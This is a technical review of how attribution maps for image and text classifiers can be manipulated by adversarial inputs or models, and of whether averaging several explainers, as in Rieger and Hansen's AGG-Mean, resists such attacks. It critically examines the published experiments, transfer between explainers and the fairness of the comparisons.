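# Combining several attribution methods to resist manipulated explanations

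## Attribution maps, attacks on them, and ways to combine them

An attribution method, or explainer, scores how much each input feature contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The scores for one input form an attribution map. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the map is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. In a credit model, the features are entries such as income and age. Developers use attribution maps to debug models, and auditors use them to check whether a model relies on something it should not, such as sex or race.

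A map serves such purposes only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on, and if nobody has tampered with it. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can change an image in ways a person can hardly see and make the explainer return something close to a map of the attacker's choice, while the classification stays the same. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, proposed computing maps with several explainers and merging them by a fixed rule such as the mean, which takes little computation. The merged map is an aggregate, and the explainers or maps that go into it are its members. The aggregate is meant to resist an attack tuned against one member.

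### Eight explainers

A model gives an input x a score f(x) for the class in question. An attribution map is a list of numbers, one for each feature of x. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every explainer makes assumptions, because it must define what it means for a feature to be absent or choose what to compare the input with. Two explainers can therefore differ on the same prediction without either containing an error.

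Gradient saliency scores feature i by the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes a little. Users often drop the sign. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the method to image classifiers. It misses features whose effect has levelled off. In Sarpong and Commey's example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.99, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.03.

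*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes how that gradient is computed. Many networks consist of layers of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Guided Backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through these units, which gives cleaner pictures. These pictures are weaker evidence than they look. Sarpong and Commey report an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which the maps stayed visually similar after the experimenters replaced the network's weights with random values.

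*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backward through the network. At each layer, it divides a unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. Several division rules exist, and they give different maps.

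Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the input with a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of features, for instance a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from b to x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(b), and they can change substantially with the choice of baseline b. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2, whereas the baseline (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second 1.

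SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input with random noise added, computes gradient saliency for each copy and averages the results. It is therefore already an aggregate of one explainer's output over many perturbed inputs. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, sums the weighted grids, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Its maps mark regions but lose fine detail.

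LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs, not its gradients. LIME makes copies of the input with some features removed or replaced, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the feature scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, with features added one at a time in random order. Computing this exactly takes about 2ᵈ evaluations for d features, so in practice SHAP uses a sample. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, which someone building a deceptive model can exploit.

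### How an attacker moves a map

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, trace the first attack on explanations to Ghorbani and colleagues, who perturbed images so that the maps changed drastically. Dombrowski and colleagues studied the targeted version of the problem. Let h(x) be the map that an explainer gives for x, and let t be a target map of the attacker's choice. The attacker looks for an input x′ with three properties:

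1. f(x′) ≈ f(x), so the model's output hardly moves;
2. h(x′) ≈ t, so the map resembles the target;
3. ‖x′ − x‖ is small, so that a person does not notice the change.

Here f stands for the whole list of class scores, so the model's confidence in every class has to survive along with the winning label. To find x′ they minimized

L(x′) = ‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

by gradient descent on the pixels, with γ setting how much the second term counts. The loss has no term for the third property; they checked afterwards that the images had stayed close to the originals. One technical obstacle arises because h often contains a gradient already, so that descending on L needs second derivatives, and for ReLU units these are zero almost everywhere. During the search they therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, and then tested the finished image on the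 original network.

For each of six explainers, they attacked 100 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, on a pretrained VGG-16 network. The target was the map of another randomly chosen image, so a picture of a dog could receive the explanation for a picture of a cat. A few thousand steps were enough, and the predicted class stayed the same in every example. The median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001.

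The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), which a very small ReLU network can compute, shows why this can happen. At (1.001, 1.000) its output is 1.001 and its gradient is (1, 0), so saliency attributes the output entirely to the first feature. Changing each coordinate by 0.001, to (1.000, 1.001), leaves the output at 1.001 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so saliency now attributes the output entirely to the second feature. Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) also switches, from (1.001, 0) to (0, 1.001).

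Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, moving a short distance along it changes the gradient's direction a lot while the output stays constant. They proved that the direction can change by at most the largest curvature times the distance moved along the surface. For a softplus network, the curvature is at most βC, where β sets how closely softplus approximates the kink of a ReLU and C depends on the weights. A smaller β makes the network smoother and so limits how much an attacker can change the gradient's direction. The proof covers only gradient saliency; the evidence for LRP and Guided Backpropagation is experimental. In the toy example, noise much larger than 0.001 would give each feature about half the credit at both points, which is the basic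 reason to expect averaging to help.

### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

The attacks above change the input and leave the model alone. In model manipulation, the attacker changes or builds the model. Baniecki and Biecek describe this as replacing f with some f′ whose predictions are about the same on the data but whose explanations differ. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders et al., 2020) gives a theoretical reason why explanations can be manipulated so freely this way. Real data occupy a thin slice of all possible inputs, and a function with fixed values on that slice can have any derivatives in the directions that lead away from it. Other attackers build a model that behaves well only on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. An attacker can also poison the data used to train or explain the model, and Baniecki and Biecek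 found no defence that clearly addressed this.

Rieger and Hansen motivate their defence with the example of a company that wants to hide discriminatory hiring. However, they assume an attacker who can alter the input but not the network, which they consider the more realistic case. That assumption seems right for an outsider who submits images to somebody else's system, but it fits the company badly because the company owns the model and can retrain it.

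Attackers also differ in what they know. All the gradient-based attacks on inputs described here assume that the attacker knows the network's weights. An attacker may also know only one explainer and optimize against it. Success against an aggregate then depends on transfer, the extent to which an attack on one explainer also works on another. Alternatively, an attacker who knows every member and the combining rule can mount an aggregate-aware attack by replacing h with the aggregate in the loss above and descending as before. Rieger and Hansen tested an average of three explainers against this kind of attacker. This test is more informative because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once its members and combining rule are known.

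### Rules for combining maps

Raw maps from different explainers are not in the same units. Integrated Gradients scores sum to a difference between two outputs, LRP scores sum to the output itself, and gradients are rates of change with no fixed sum. In a plain average, a map with scores a thousand times larger than the others would almost entirely determine the result. Rieger and Hansen therefore rescale each map so that its scores sum to one, which they connect with the assumption that all the explainers are equally good estimators. In signed maps, positive and negative scores can nearly cancel, and dividing by a sum close to zero inflates every score. Taking absolute values first avoids this but no longer separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. The maps must also have the same features. For example, a LIME score for an image patch can be compared with pixel scores only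 after choosing how to spread it over the patch's pixels.

Once the maps are on one scale, four rules cover most of the ways one would try to combine them. The normalized mean averages each feature's scores across the maps. The median takes the middle score. A rank combination replaces each score with the feature's rank in its map and averages the ranks. The product multiplies the scores. Only the mean and the median need the normalization, because ranks do not depend on scale and rescaling one map multiplies every feature's product by the same number.

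Suppose a model has five features, one of them sensitive, and three explainers score the sensitive one 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The scores in each map sum to one, and the other four features share the rest equally, so the sensitive feature ranks first in all three maps. An attacker then lowers the first explainer's score for the sensitive feature to 0, and then the second's.

| Rule | No attack | First score at 0 | First two at 0 |
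|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rank (1 is highest) | 1 | 2.33 | 3.67 |

The median is the most resistant to one manipulated member but fails abruptly when more are manipulated, while the mean degrades gradually. One member out of J can shift the mean of non-negative normalized maps by at most 1/J. The median stays within the range of the unmanipulated scores as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the members. The product is the worst choice against an attacker who wants to hide a feature, because a single zero erases it. It does well against an attacker who wants to make an irrelevant feature look important, because one unmanipulated score near zero keeps the product low.

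Each map must still sum to one, so what the user sees also depends on where the removed credit goes. If all of it goes to one harmless feature, this decoy reaches a mean of 0.29 when one member is captured, still below the sensitive feature's 0.33. When two are captured, the decoy's mean rises to 0.425 and the sensitive feature's falls to 0.20.

The example favors the defender by assuming that the attacker changes one explainer's scores while the others stay the same. All the explainers compute their maps from the same altered input and the same network, so a change aimed at one may affect them all. An attacker who knows the maps are combined will also look for a change that affects them all. Combining ranks makes this slightly harder, since ranks change in jumps and have no useful gradient, but an attacker could presumably substitute a smooth approximation, as Dombrowski and colleagues did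 for the ReLU.

### Measuring whether an attack worked

The experiments repeatedly use three measures, each of which compares two maps pixel by pixel. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the two maps rise and fall together exactly, about 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one is high where the other is low. It ignores overall scale. The top-10% overlap is the share of the highest-scoring tenth of pixels that the two maps have in common. Unrelated maps would share about 10% by chance. This measure comes closest to what a person notices in a heatmap, which is where the bright spots are. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the two maps' scores, so lower values mean more similar maps. Its values are very small because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 scores that sum to one, which makes the average score about 0.00002 and puts squared differences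 around a billionth. Rieger and Hansen note that it matched visible changes poorly, probably because a few extreme pixels dominate it.

An attack succeeds when the attacked map is close to the target. Some explainers give similar maps for any two images, so high similarity alone may not show that the attack worked. Rieger and Hansen therefore subtract the similarity that the original map already had with the target. If the original map correlated with the target at 0.2 and the attacked map correlates with it at 0.9, the attack has gained 0.7. A gain of 0 means the attack achieved nothing. For the mean squared error the sign flips, so a successful attack has a negative score.

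All three measures capture how far a map moves, not how faithful it is. An explainer that returned the same picture for every image would be worthless, but its gain would be exactly 0 under any attack on the input.

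## Whether an attack on one explainer fools the others

The worked example in the last section assumed that an attacker could lower one explainer's score without changing the others. If that assumption fails, an attack on one explainer also moves the average, even if the attacker doesn't know that anyone computes one. One can test the assumption by altering an input to fool one explainer and then computing the other explainers' maps for the same altered input.

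### Attacks that change the class and keep the map

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, ran this test on images with four explainers, each attacked in turn. Their attacker has a different aim from the one in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments. When someone alters an image so that a classifier gets it wrong, the attribution map often looks odd as well, so a person checking the maps could catch the attack. The attacker therefore wants the class to change and the map to stay as it was. The attack, which they call ADV², minimizes

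L(x′) = −log f_c(x′) + λ‖h(x′) − t‖²

over images x′ in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small bound. Here f_c is the probability of the wrong class c that the attacker wants, h is the explainer, and λ sets the weight of the second term. In the transfer experiment, the target map t is the map of the unaltered image.

The four explainers work differently. GRAD is gradient saliency. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, adds up the grids in the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its connection to the class score. MASK searches for a small part of the image that lowers the class score when replaced with noise. RTS trains a second network to produce a similar mask in one pass, without a search. Zhang and colleagues needed a different version of the attack for each explainer. Against MASK, they had to alternate between updating the map and updating the image, because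 MASK's map is itself the result of an optimization.

On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, ADV² produced the chosen wrong class for at least 98% of the test images, whichever explainer it targeted. Zhang and colleagues then computed the other three explainers' maps for the images made against each one. The table gives the L1 distance, the average absolute difference per pixel between the altered image's map and the original's. A small distance means the map still looks normal, so the attacker has succeeded. The last column is for PGD (projected gradient descent), an ordinary attack designed only to change the class.

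| Map computed with | Attack on GRAD | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The distances run from 0.01 to 0.09 on the targeted explainer and from 0.09 to 0.74 on the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer seems low, and that the maps on other explainers are about as poor as those PGD gives. That is a fair description of the typical entry, but the entries vary a lot. They have to be compared with PGD row by row, because some explainers' maps change less than others under any attack. A distance of 0.09 is a success on MASK, where PGD gives 0.28, but barely an improvement on GRAD, where PGD gives 0.10. In the twelve entries where the attack targeted a different explainer,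 the distance is below the PGD value in the same row six times, equal to it once and above it five times. So in half the cases, attacking one explainer made another's map look more normal than an attack that ignored explanations did.

Some of these gains are large. On MASK, PGD leaves a distance of 0.28, and a direct attack reduces it to 0.09. The attack on CAM reduces it to 0.18 without using MASK, a little over half of the direct attack's improvement. Measured the same way, the attack on CAM achieves 43% of the direct attack's improvement on RTS, and the attack on RTS achieves 42% on MASK. The smallest of the six gains, from CAM to GRAD, is 0.01 and could be noise, since the table has no error bars.

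The attack on MASK had the opposite effect, moving all three other maps further from normal than PGD did. On RTS the distance rose to 0.74, more than three times the PGD value, so anyone who compared the MASK and RTS maps would notice something wrong.

Zhang and colleagues speculate that transfer is low because each explainer captures only one aspect of the network. GRAD uses the gradient alone. CAM uses the deep layers but not how the output responds to changes in the input, and MASK does the reverse. RTS depends on its own encoder, a ResNet trained on the same kind of images. To fool one explainer, the attacker only has to make the altered image resemble the original in one respect. The table partly fits this account, because CAM and RTS both use deep ResNet features and are the only pair for which attacks carry over in both directions. MASK fits less well. A shared aspect should presumably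 help the attacker in both directions, but attacks on the other three explainers carry over to MASK to some degree, while attacks on MASK carry over to none of them.

Some explainers also have a built-in reason to react when the class changes. Integrated Gradients scores sum to f(x) − f(b), so if an attack raises the score for one class, the scores in that class's map must rise by the same total:

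Σᵢ |hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x)| ≥ |f(x′) − f(x)|

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this bound with the original image as the baseline, and note that it may be too loose to stop an attack. It is loose for images because a probability can change by at most 1, a change that is invisible when spread over the roughly 150,000 color values of an ImageNet picture. Rescaling each map to sum to one, as Rieger and Hansen do before averaging, removes the signal completely. The bound also gives no protection when the attacker doesn't change the model's output.

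A later experiment suggests that maps can stay fairly normal even when nobody attacks the explainer. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) looked for universal perturbations, which are single patterns of small pixel changes that each fool the classifier on most images. They trained separate perturbations against CAM, Grad-CAM and RTS but checked each only with the explainer it targeted, so those results do not show whether an attack on one explainer fools the others. Their baseline results are relevant to that question because they include all three explainers' maps for a universal perturbation made with GUAP, an earlier method that ignores explanations. On ImageNet with the classifier DenseNet-121, GUAP changed the class of 77% of the images. The table gives the overlap between the maps before and after the perturbation, measured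 as the area both maps highlight divided by the area either highlights.

| Perturbation | CAM | Grad-CAM | RTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUAP, one perturbation for all three | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Best perturbation trained against that explainer | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Zhang and colleagues count a map as plausible when this overlap exceeds 0.5. For one perturbation that ignores explanations, the average overlap is above that threshold for CAM and RTS and just below it for Grad-CAM. These averages presumably include images whose class did not change, which would raise them. Even so, the attack built to fool the explainer improved on them by only 0.04 for CAM and 0.05 for Grad-CAM. Comparing several coarse maps would therefore miss many attacks, even if attacks on one explainer rarely fool the others.

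### Attacks that move the map and keep the class

These results do not settle the case that matters most for fairwashing, where the attacker wants to hide what a prediction rests on without changing the prediction. When an attack changes the predicted class, the unattacked explainers have a new output to explain, so their maps naturally change too. When the output stays the same, that cause is absent. If the attack does not transfer, these explainers still give roughly the original map, and the average keeps most of it.

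Rieger and Hansen tested whether an attack on one explainer fools another, using 100 images and the VGG-16 classifier. They altered each image so that Guided Backpropagation produced a map close to that of another image, then computed the LRP map of the altered image. This represents a defender who keeps the choice of explainer secret or picks one at random. For each image they plotted the attack's gain under both explainers, using the measures from the last section. The two gains would be equal if the attack transferred fully. For most images, the gains in correlation and top-10% overlap were smaller under LRP, so Rieger and Hansen conclude that attacks transfer poorly. They also plotted other pairings of saliency, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and Integrated Gradients. But they published no averages for any pair, and a gain smaller than the one under the attacked explainer can still be large.

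An experiment with more explainers points the other way. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, attacked ResNet-18 classifiers trained on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They used the method of Dombrowski and colleagues and chose as their target a map that highlights only a square in the top left corner. They attacked just two explainers directly, gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients, and both gave way. For the other nine they reused the images from these two attacks:

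- They used the images made against Integrated Gradients to test a variant that combines it with SmoothGrad.
- They used the images made against saliency to test SmoothGrad and two close variants of it, DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a reference input backward through the network), Occlusion (which slides a blank square over the image and records how far the score drops), Kernel SHAP, LIME and Anchor.

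Unlike the rest, Anchor looks for a set of features sufficient to keep the prediction the same, and it comes with a formal guarantee of stability.

As the attack proceeded, most of these maps moved closer to the target. The exceptions were Anchor and LIME on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues observe that explainers which need only the model's outputs were harder to manipulate than those which use its gradients, but Occlusion and Kernel SHAP need only outputs, and their maps also moved closer to the target. The experiment tested LIME and Anchor only against an attack designed for saliency, so an attack aimed directly at LIME might well do better.

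Rieger and Hansen found that the transferred attack was weaker than a direct one. He et al. found that the map was closer to the target after the transferred attack than before it. Partial transfer would produce both results, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Neither experiment quantifies how much of the attack's effect transfers, and He et al. measured closeness by mean squared error, which Rieger and Hansen found to match visible changes poorly.

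The choice of target may also have helped He and colleagues' attack carry over to other explainers. An attack can shift several maps at once by making the model's output depend on the corner of the image. Occlusion would then correctly highlight the corner, since covering it would lower the score. The maps would be accurate for the altered image and would mislead only a user who thinks they describe the original. No choice of explainers could correct this. He and colleagues did not test whether their attack worked this way.

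### Text classifiers

Transfer also occurs with text, although the attack there has an easier goal. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) replaced a few words with synonyms to change the attribution map without changing the predicted class. Their attack needs no gradients. It ranks the words by how much the map changes when each one is blanked out. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries up to 15 synonyms of the same part of speech for each word and keeps the one that moves the map furthest from the original without changing the predicted class. They tested the attack on three explainers: saliency, Integrated Gradients and attention weights, which determine how much each word feeds into the next layer in many language models.

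Ivankay and colleagues then took texts altered against one combination of model and explainer and measured how much the maps changed under other combinations. As a baseline, they replaced random words with random synonyms. Transferred attacks changed the maps more than the baseline did, though much less than direct attacks. With about 10% of the words replaced, some transferred attacks lowered the average correlation with the original map by about 0.4 more than random replacement. They changed the model and the explainer together, and their summary does not separate the two effects. An attack might therefore transfer better from saliency to Integrated Gradients on the same model than these figures suggest.

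They also built attacks that do not query the model. From thousands of successful attacks on half of the test texts, they compiled a list of the most common replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie" and "decent" for "good". Applying this one list to the other half of the texts lowered the correlation for various models and explainers. However, the list came from attacks on all three explainers, so this result does not test whether an attack transfers to a new one.

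These attacks have no target map and only push each map away from its original. This matters a great deal for an aggregate, because if the members move in different directions, averaging cancels part of the damage. To promote a particular harmless word to the top of the average, the attacker would have to move several maps the same way, which Ivankay and colleagues did not test. Their results are stronger evidence of how unstable explanations of text are than of how well an average would hold up.

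### Choosing members

When choosing explainers for an aggregate, it matters which ones fail together. In the max(x₁, x₂) example from the last section, moving the input from (1.001, 1.000) to (1.000, 1.001) flips both gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients but hardly changes the Shapley values with the baseline (0, 0). Before the move, the first feature raises the output by 1.001 if it is added first and by 0.001 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.501. After the move, it is 0.500.

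Suppose a defender combines these three explainers after rescaling their maps to sum to one. The first feature's scores are 1, 1 and about 0.5 before the attack, and 0, 0 and about 0.5 after it. The mean falls from 0.83 to 0.17 and the median from 1 to 0. The median offers no protection because a single small change moves two of the three scores from 1 to 0.

This also weakens the guarantee for the mean, since a perturbation that fools k of the J members at once can shift it by k/J instead of 1/J. Of the ten explainers in He and colleagues' main comparison, seven work by passing gradients or similar quantities backward through the network. A plain average of all ten would look diverse but leave up to 70% of the weight exposed to one attack, if that attack carried over fully. A defender could average within each family first and then across families. With the three remaining explainers as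 a second family, each family would get half the weight, which would cap the exposure at 50%.

Sorting explainers into families by how they work is only a rough guide, though. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their attack on GRAD extends to DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and LRP because all of these are gradient-centered. They mean that the attack method could be reused with a new optimization, which does not show that one altered image would fool them all. Guided Backpropagation and LRP both work backward through the network, but Rieger and Hansen found that attacks on one transferred poorly to the other. This may be because Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals, so an attacker can change its map without changing the true gradient by the same amount. Conversely, MASK and Occlusion make little or no use of gradients in defining importance, yet attacks aimed at other explainers affected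 both. Of the six pairs in Zhang and colleagues' table, GRAD and RTS are the only pair in which neither attack beat PGD on the other explainer, which few people would have predicted from the descriptions alone. It would be safer to measure transfer on the model in question, in both directions, and compare the results with those of an attack that ignores explanations.

Resistance to transferred attacks is also not enough reason to include an explainer. He and colleagues tested whether each explainer's map follows a known gradual change, such as the network learning to respond to a planted mark in the image. A score of 1 means the map and the change move together perfectly. Anchor and LIME, the two explainers that had resisted on CIFAR-10, scored 0.23 and 0.51. Integrated Gradients, which the researchers manipulated directly, averaged 0.62 on the same images. An explainer can be stable partly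 because it responds weakly to what the model is doing, and including it would steady the ensemble's average while adding little information.

All of these measurements cover only attacks aimed at one explainer. Even if such attacks transfer poorly to the others, a single change could still alter all the maps at once, and Zhang and colleagues warned that attackers might look for one.

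## An average of three explainers against an attacker who knows the mixture

Zhang and colleagues suggested an ensemble of explainers in 2018, before Rieger and Hansen published their defence. They expected several complementary explainers to give a fuller picture of the network and be harder to fool. But they noted that explainers often give quite different maps for the same image, and that it is unclear how best to combine them. They also noted that an attacker who knows about the ensemble can optimize against all its members together. They left both problems for later work and did not test an ensemble.

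Rieger and Hansen took the normalized mean of the maps from gradient saliency, Guided Backpropagation and LRP and called the result AGG-Mean. They left Integrated Gradients out of the average because it needs about thirty times as much computation, and used it only for comparison. Their adaptive attacker knows the network's weights, the three explainers and their proportions in the mixture. The attacker uses the loss of Dombrowski and colleagues, with the average in place of a single explainer. The target t is the average map of another image.

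In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek say the defence works because the attack targets only one explainer, so the ensemble stays close to the original map. That explanation fits an attacker who doesn't know about the average. But Rieger and Hansen's figures for AGG-Mean come from attacks on the average itself, so its resistance there needs another explanation.

### What the error formula guarantees

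Rieger and Hansen support the defence with a short derivation. Assume that a true map h* exists for the image, and measure an explainer's error by the squared distance between its map and h*. For J explainers with maps h₁, …, h_J and average h̄, each member's deviation from the truth splits into two parts:

hⱼ − h* = (hⱼ − h̄) + (h̄ − h*)

Squaring this and averaging over the members gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term contains the sum of the deviations hⱼ − h̄, which is zero because deviations from a mean always cancel. What remains is

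(1/J) Σⱼ ‖hⱼ − h*‖² = ‖h̄ − h*‖² + (1/J) Σⱼ ‖hⱼ − h̄‖²

The mean error of the members equals the error of their average plus their spread around that average. The spread cannot be negative, so the average's error is never larger than the members' mean error. The two errors are equal only when all the maps are identical.

In the earlier example, three explainers scored the sensitive feature 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. If its true score is 0.3, their squared errors are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, with a mean of about 0.047. The average score of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.04, and the spread of the scores accounts for the other 0.007. The average therefore has a lower squared error than the explainers' mean, but a higher one than the best explainer. The formula allows this, and a user who knew which explainer was best would do better to use it alone.

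The formula also doesn't show that averaging resists attacks, because it compares maps of a single input, whereas an attack changes the input. Showing resistance would require a bound on how far h̄ moves when x becomes x′. The formula holds for any reference map, whether or not it is the true one. If the attacker's target t replaces h*, the formula shows that the average is at least as close to the target as its members typically are. If an attack moves every member exactly onto t, the spread is zero, the average is also t, and the formula still holds.

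### How far the attack moved the average

Rieger and Hansen attacked 100 images on a pretrained VGG-16, once for each single explainer and once for AGG-Mean. The table gives the mean results. The first three numeric columns show gains toward the target, so values nearer zero mean more resistance. The last column shows the mean squared change in the image.

| Attacked explainer | Gain in correlation | Gain in top-10% overlap | Change in squared error (×10⁻⁹) | Change in the image |
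|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.74 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | −3.25 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | −1.45 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | −1.76 | 0.0102 |
| AGG-Mean | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.89 | 0.0013 |

The average resisted the attack better than each individual explainer, as measured by correlation and overlap. The standard errors for these two measures are about 0.01, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the gap. Rieger and Hansen also compared the average with Guided Backpropagation image by image, and the average changed less for most images.

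Still, a gain of 0.54 in correlation is large, at about 70% of the mean gain of 0.77 for the three members. Rieger and Hansen don't publish the correlations before the attack, but if an average map started at a correlation of 0.2 with its target, this gain would raise it to 0.74. The top tenth of a map is about 5,000 pixels. The attack on the average made about 1,200 more of them overlap with the target, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 for the single explainers.

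On squared error, the average and plain saliency are almost tied, and the larger gaps in that column mean little. An attack can reduce the squared error by at most the squared distance between the map and its target before the attack. Averaged maps start closer to their targets than the members' maps do, because the squared length of a mean difference is never larger than the mean squared length of the differences. This is also why averages have a smaller error. An attack therefore had less squared error to remove from the average. An explainer with nearly uniform maps would look robust on this measure even if an attacker could freely rearrange its bright spots.

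Rieger and Hansen also tried an attack, taken from Ghorbani and colleagues, that tries to make a square in the middle of the image look irrelevant. This is closer to fairwashing than an attack that imitates another image's map is, because the aim is to hide something. Before the attack, the square held between 34% and 41% of the relevance, depending on the explainer. Afterwards, the average kept 14% of what had been there, saliency 6%, Integrated Gradients 4%, Guided Backpropagation 2% and LRP 1%. The average kept more than twice as much as the best single explainer, but the square's share of the average map still fell from 37% to about 5%.

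An earlier version, *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019), gives different figures for this attack. The average kept 31%, Integrated Gradients 21%, saliency 20% and the other two 2% each. Both versions describe a centered square "in size a quarter of the image", but in 2019 it held only 9% to 11% of the relevance before the attack. An even map would put 25% of its relevance in a square with a quarter of the image's area, and about 6% in a square whose sides are a quarter as long. The two versions may therefore have used squares of different sizes, though neither mentions a change. The average kept the most in both versions, about 1.5 times as much as the best single explainer in 2019 and 2.3 times as much in 2020.

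Rieger and Hansen (2020) tested these attacks on one network. An average of three explainers was harder to manipulate than any of four single explainers, but the attacker still achieved most of their goal. These results fall short of the abstract's claim that through aggregation "the network becomes robust against manipulation", even when the attacker knows the weights and the explainers. In the appendix, Rieger and Hansen describe the average as "not completely robust" to the blanking attack.

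### Attacks of unequal size

Even the weaker claim depends on whether the attacks were equally strong. The attack on AGG-Mean changed the images least, and Rieger and Hansen take this as further support for their defence. Researchers who study attacks on classifiers usually consider a defence weaker the less an attacker has to change the input. Neither reading is reliable here, because the attacks differed in how much they changed both the image and the map.

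The attack on saliency moved the image about 1.4 times as far as the attack on the average, taking distance as the square root of the squared change. The factor was 1.9 for LRP, 2.8 for Integrated Gradients and 2.9 for Guided Backpropagation. Dividing each gain by this relative distance gives a rough figure for the attacker's gain per unit of change.

| Attacked explainer | Relative distance | Correlation gain per unit | Overlap gain per unit |
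|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2.9 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| LRP | 1.9 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.8 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| AGG-Mean | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

By this measure, the average has no clear advantage. Per unit of image change, the attacker gains the most correlation against the average, and its gain in overlap falls in the middle. The calculation is crude and probably unfair to the average. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so raising it presumably takes more image change the higher it already is, and the attacks on single explainers reached higher correlations. But the published figures do not rule out that the average held up better mainly because its attacker changed the image less.

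Rieger and Hansen ran the attack on the average for 1,500 steps with a step size of 0.001, and they don't report trying more or larger steps. For the single explainers, they mostly copied the settings of Dombrowski and colleagues, who presumably chose them to make the attacks succeed. The loss did not prevent the attacker from changing the image further. The search may have reached a point where no further step helped, or stopped while the map was still moving toward the target.

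Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, made such a comparison fairer by stopping every attack once the mean squared change in the image reached 0.001. They also limited the change in each color value to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They used the same kind of loss on VGG-16 and 100 pairs of ImageNet images, and compared five common explainers with their own, Sharing Ratio Decomposition, which passes credit backward between whole groups of units at each image location. Their explainer preserved the original map best.

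Kim and colleagues also compared the attacked map with the original map instead of the target. The choice matters because an attack can ruin the original map without bringing it close to the target. Such an attack would show almost no gain on Rieger and Hansen's measures, but the user would still get a useless map. Kim and colleagues did not test an average of explainers, so their experiment provides a better procedure but no results for AGG-Mean.

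No independent replication of the AGG-Mean experiment seems to exist, but other researchers have reused the attack on single explainers. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes using a copy of Dombrowski and colleagues' code to attack LRP maps for 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers. The attack succeeded, but when the researchers split each manipulated map into components, the leading component had changed least. Adding more components brought the map closer to the attacker's target. Some of the original explanation may therefore survive in a manipulated map, which would give a defender an option besides averaging.

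### Attacks and explainers missing from the test

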